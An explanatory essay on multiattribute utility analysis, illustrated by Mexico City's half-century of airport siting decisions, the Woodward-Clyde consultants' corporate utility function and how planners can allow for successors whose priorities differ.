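Suppose only cost and capacity matter, with invented constants of 0.5 for cost and 0.7 for capacity. *K* is then about −0.57. Going from the worst capacity to the best adds 0.7 to the utility of a plan with the worst cost, but only 0.5 to that of a plan with the best cost. Unlike the weighted sum, this function can represent a dislike of getting the worst of both attributes at once. A coin toss between the best of both and the worst of both has an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for a coin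 toss between the best cost with the worst capacity and the worst cost with the best capacity.

For the airport, a function of this kind requires six single-attribute curves and six constants. The analyst can check the two conditions by asking only about trade-offs between two attributes at a time and gambles that vary a single attribute. Keeney nevertheless called the measurement of preferences the weakest link in decision analysis. He noted that a team might spend years modelling the consequences of a policy and then leave the decision-maker perhaps a week to think about what she wanted.

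### What to commit to first

The first model compared long-term plans, but the president did not have to settle everything in 1971. Mexican presidents serve a single six-year term, so a plan running to 2000 would span five presidencies. The consultants built a second model to examine how the government should proceed. It included less tangible factors, such as political effects, prestige, overall effectiveness and flexibility to adapt the policy.

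Scoring flexibility as an attribute is quicker than drawing every later choice in a tree and solving it backwards, but the score doesn't show why the flexibility is valuable. An option to move flights to Zumpango could be valuable because traffic might grow faster than expected, or because a later government might care more about noise. *Value of Options in Airport Expansion* explicitly models the option to add runways and a terminal at the same airport, tracing how demand could rise or fall in successive periods. This gives flexibility a price, but only as protection against uncertain demand, with the owner's priorities held fixed.

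According to Borins, Raiffa recommended upgrading the existing airport before making a huge and irrevocable commitment to Zumpango. Keeney wrote that the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear. *Multiattribute preference analysis for transportation systems evaluation* (de Neufville and Keeney, 1973) uses the case to discuss the method's strengths and limitations.

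Keeney was assessing his own work, and Borins wrote decades later as an admirer of Raiffa. But their accounts are consistent, and Keeney's caution about the final decision makes his claim about the ministry more credible. If the ministry moved away from a plan it had favoured, the analysis probably had some influence. The officials may have kept the same priorities but learned that an immediate move to Zumpango served those priorities less well than they had thought.

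### The land at Zumpango

The government expropriated land for an airport at Zumpango in 1974. This could have been the start of the large project the ministry had originally wanted, or a way to keep the site available while the old airport continued to operate. The expropriation therefore doesn't show whether the president had accepted the advice.

Borins reports that local opposition prevented the airport and that the government revoked the expropriation in 2001, during Vicente Fox's presidency. The residents may have opposed losing their land from the beginning, in which case their priorities had not changed and the government learned how strong their opposition was. Money may also have mattered, since Mexico devalued its currency in 1976 and suffered a debt crisis in 1982. The reasons for the long delay are much less certain than the land's return, which is well established.

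Meanwhile, the existing airport's capacity grew to nearly 40 million passengers a year, according to Borins. He credits better aircraft electronics, higher charges at busy times and more public transport to the airport, among other changes. The available options had improved because the same site could handle far more traffic. A later estimate put the airport's capacity at only 33 million and its traffic about 8.5 million above that, so part of the growth was more crowding.

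Borins found a similar history in Toronto. The Canadian government expropriated land for a second airport at Pickering, 50 kilometres from the existing one, and opposition stopped that project too. The existing airport grew to 41 million passengers. The case supports the idea that planners underestimated how far old airports could expand. However, Borins chose it because he had written his doctoral dissertation about it, not at random.

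### Two attempts at Texcoco

The new airport became a national issue again under Fox. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, his government revived a plan that was almost thirty years old. His transport secretary commissioned studies and announced the project, arguing that the old airport was near capacity and that a new one would help the economy.

The people deciding had clearly changed. The PRI, which had long governed Mexico, lost the capital to the PRD in 1997 and the presidency to the PAN in 2000, though it still governed the State of Mexico, which surrounds the capital. The evidence that priorities had changed is weaker, since the new government had taken up an old plan for familiar reasons. Residents of Atenco and Texcoco resisted the loss of their land in 2001 and 2002, and Fox's government abandoned the project. As at Zumpango, officials may have underestimated an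 existing objection.

Enrique Peña Nieto's government tried again in 2014. It considered three options: a new airport on the lake bed about 5 kilometres from the old one, the old airport combined with one at Toluca, and the old airport combined with a new one at Tizayuca. It chose the lake bed. The new airport would replace the old one, so this choice reversed the incremental approach Raiffa had recommended. More crowded runways and terminals could plausibly explain the reversal, but the government was also choosing from a different list of sites.

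The project's stated aims were wider than the six attributes of 1971. In a presentation, the Mexican government called it a tool for improving the quality of life in central Mexico and promised 1,000 hectares of new lagoons that would triple the area's capacity to regulate water. These promises may reflect new priorities, but they are weak evidence because a government promoting an airport has good reason to mention every benefit. The consultants' second model had also already included political effects and prestige.

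WRI's *Observatorio Ciudadano NAICM* gave the project's official cost as 169 billion pesos and warned that it could cause deep, long-lasting harm if badly executed. *Site Selection of the New Mexico City Airport* (2015) has a much narrower aim, which is to choose the location that maximises the expected number of passengers. A government with that single, unchanging objective might still move the airport if its forecasts of demand changed.

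### A vote, a cancellation and a third site

Andrés Manuel López Obrador won the presidency in 2018 and held a public vote on the airport before taking office. About a million people took part, and roughly 70 per cent chose to convert the air base at Santa Lucía instead of finishing the airport at Texcoco. He then cancelled the Texcoco project. The voters had chosen to take part and were a small fraction of the electorate, so the result can't show what most Mexicans wanted, or whether they had wanted something different in 2014.

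Experts disagreed about whether the alternative would work. Mexico News Daily described an expert report that raised concerns that aircraft could fly dangerously close together, because Santa Lucía and the other airport would share limited airspace. Chilean specialists cited in the report thought the two airports could coexist but urged a thorough study. Santa Lucía could open much sooner, while Texcoco was closer to central Mexico City. IATA, the airlines' trade association, forecast that without the new airport the city would lack capacity for 20 million passengers a year by 2035. By contrast, a comparison by Foro Consultivo, a Mexican advisory body on science, put the combined capacity of the old airport and Santa Lucía at 80 to 100 million.

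Foro Consultivo put the cost of cancelling Texcoco at 100 billion pesos, with 60 billion for completed work and 40 billion in unrecoverable contract costs. The 60 billion was already spent whichever airport the government chose, and decision analysis counts only what each option would cost from then on. The comparison below assumes that the original 169 billion estimate was correct and that the government could avoid the 40 billion by continuing.

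| Billions of pesos | Finish Texcoco | Switch to Santa Lucía |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining construction | 109 | 70 |
| Contract costs caused by cancelling | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 109 | 110 |

The two options cost almost the same on these figures. Switching would have been comparatively cheaper if Texcoco had gone over budget or if the government had already paid part of the 40 billion, but the Santa Lucía figure covers only a first phase. The choice therefore depended largely on other attributes, such as access, airspace, capacity and the effects on the lake bed.

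The change of government is the best-supported explanation for the cancellation. López Obrador's priorities probably differed from Peña Nieto's, but we can't separate the influence of his priorities from that of his beliefs about cost, corruption or airspace by looking only at the decision. The experts' forecasts differed, but that doesn't show that new evidence had changed them.

Santa Lucía opened in 2022 as Felipe Ángeles International Airport. It lies in the municipality of Zumpango, the district where the ministry had wanted to build half a century earlier. As of 2026, Mexico City relies on both Santa Lucía and the old airport. AICM, the company that runs the old airport, issued a development programme for it under the Navy ministry in 2025 or later. The programme draws on industry forecasts for the next thirty years.

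### Judging the advice by what happened

Borins thinks that events showed Raiffa's thinking was prescient. The old airport's long survival counts against the view that Mexico City urgently needed to abandon it in the 1970s. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the ministry had built at Zumpango then. The city's residents might have had less noise and crowding for forty years, or the government might have paid for an airport that few passengers wanted to travel to.

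A good decision can also turn out badly. A fair judgement of the consultants' advice depends on whether their probabilities were reasonable in 1971 and whether their utility function represented the right people's priorities. Later traffic figures help in assessing the probabilities, but a single outcome is a weak test, because an event given a 30 per cent chance can happen even if that estimate was right.

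The case is much better evidence that a long-term plan can fail to bind later governments. The state took land at Zumpango and gave it back, announced an airport at Texcoco and withdrew the plan, and then started to build there and stopped. Mexico City may not be typical, because analysts and historians are more likely to write about a dramatic reversal than about an airport that opened on schedule.

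### A firm that wanted to reuse its utility function

Around the same time, Keeney helped an organisation record its objectives without a particular decision in mind. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes this work for Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering and environmental firms with about $25 million in annual fees. The group's managers wanted to discuss their disagreements more precisely and to evaluate long-range plans.

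In 1972 a committee listed and weighted twelve attributes without considering the range of each one. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms, revised the list to ten attributes in 1974. They also checked what the scales meant in practice. The committee had set an ideal average of 2.25 for formal training, on a scale that counted a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3. If a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, half would need a doctorate to reach that average. Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1. He may have wanted the same kind of firm as before but understood the number better.

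Nair's answers show how analysts obtain scaling constants. He judged retained earnings of 8 per cent of fees, with everything else at its worst, to be as good as a gamble with a 0.67 chance of everything at its best and a 0.33 chance of everything at its worst. The constant for retained earnings was therefore 0.67. He also judged the best growth in the retirement plan to be as good as retained earnings of 3 per cent, which had a utility of 0.66 on the earnings curve. Multiplying 0.66 by 0.67 gives the retirement plan a constant of 0.44.

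The ten constants added up to 4.505, so the weighted sum was unsuitable and *K* was close to its minimum of −1. Raising the retirement plan from its worst level to its best added 0.44 if everything else was at its worst, but only about 0.15 if retained earnings were already at their best. The committee generally felt that a firm with plenty of retained earnings could use them to repair its other weaknesses.

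That feeling depended on the period the figures covered. When Nair treated them as results for one year, his constant for retained earnings was 0.75. It fell to 0.67 when he treated them as averages over three years, because the firm would have to wait longer to put things right. An analyst who compared the two constants without checking the period could mistake the difference for a change in priorities.

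The weights from 1972 are an even less reliable baseline. Formal training tied for seventh among the twelve attributes that year, with a weight of 0.075, and had the second-largest constant in 1974. But the method, the range and the person answering had all changed. Narrowing the range should, if anything, have made formal training less important, so the rise must have come from the other changes or from a real change of mind, and we can't tell which from the numbers.

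Nair went through the same questions with the rest of the committee and made small changes to reach what Keeney called a consensus function. Agreement was probably easier than it would have been in a government, since all the firm's shareholders were senior professionals on its staff. The directors still did not intend to follow the function blindly.

Keeney expected the function to change as people's needs and the firm's circumstances changed. A pension law passed in 1974 seemed likely to alter the value of the retirement plan, and the firm was examining its effects. In late 1974 Woodward-Clyde also reorganised from a holding company into a single firm with five regional divisions. Many directors judged the reorganisation by whether it would improve performance on the listed attributes. The list therefore stayed in use through a change in the firm's structure, but Keeney wrote too soon afterwards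 to show whether it would stay in use after a change of directors.

### When the next government disagrees

The airport's utility function belonged to one official, but the president made the decision and later presidents could undo it. One president may prefer Texcoco and the next Santa Lucía without anyone changing their mind. An analyst who treats "the government" as a single person will then record a change in preferences that no individual went through. The same problem arises when a town is surveyed twice and different residents answer each time.

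Measuring several people's priorities at the start would at least reveal existing disagreements. In another study that Keeney summarises, an analyst studying nuclear power sites in New England obtained separate utility functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups. He obtained them from people who knew each group's interests, so they may not have matched what the groups themselves would have said. In a study of treatments for cleft lip and palate, 89 clinicians and 30 parents answered questions directly, and the two groups' preferences differed little. A single utility function was much easier to defend there than it would be for an airport whose neighbours stood to lose their land.

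Such measurements can't include people who have not yet entered politics. The party that cancelled Texcoco, for example, did not exist in 1971. A planner can still allow for a successor who may disagree, just as a sophisticated planner allows for a later self with different priorities. Suppose that, by the present government's utilities, a new airport is worth 100 if it is finished and −20 if a successor cancels it, while upgrading the old airport is worth 50. The government should start the new airport only if the chance of finishing it is above about 58 per cent.

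The government could try to protect the project by spending quickly and signing contracts that are expensive to break. If that raised the loss from cancellation to 40, the project would need a survival chance above about 64 per cent to be worth starting, so the extra commitment would have to make cancellation considerably less likely. At Texcoco, the next president cancelled the airport despite tens of billions of pesos in completed work and contracts.

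A successor can reject her predecessor's priorities without discarding the whole analysis. She can keep the list of attributes, replace the old scaling constants with her own, and recalculate the best plan before updating any forecasts. If the best plan changes, her priorities are enough to explain the difference. She can then restore the old constants and update only the forecasts to see whether new information would also have led her predecessor to change the plan.
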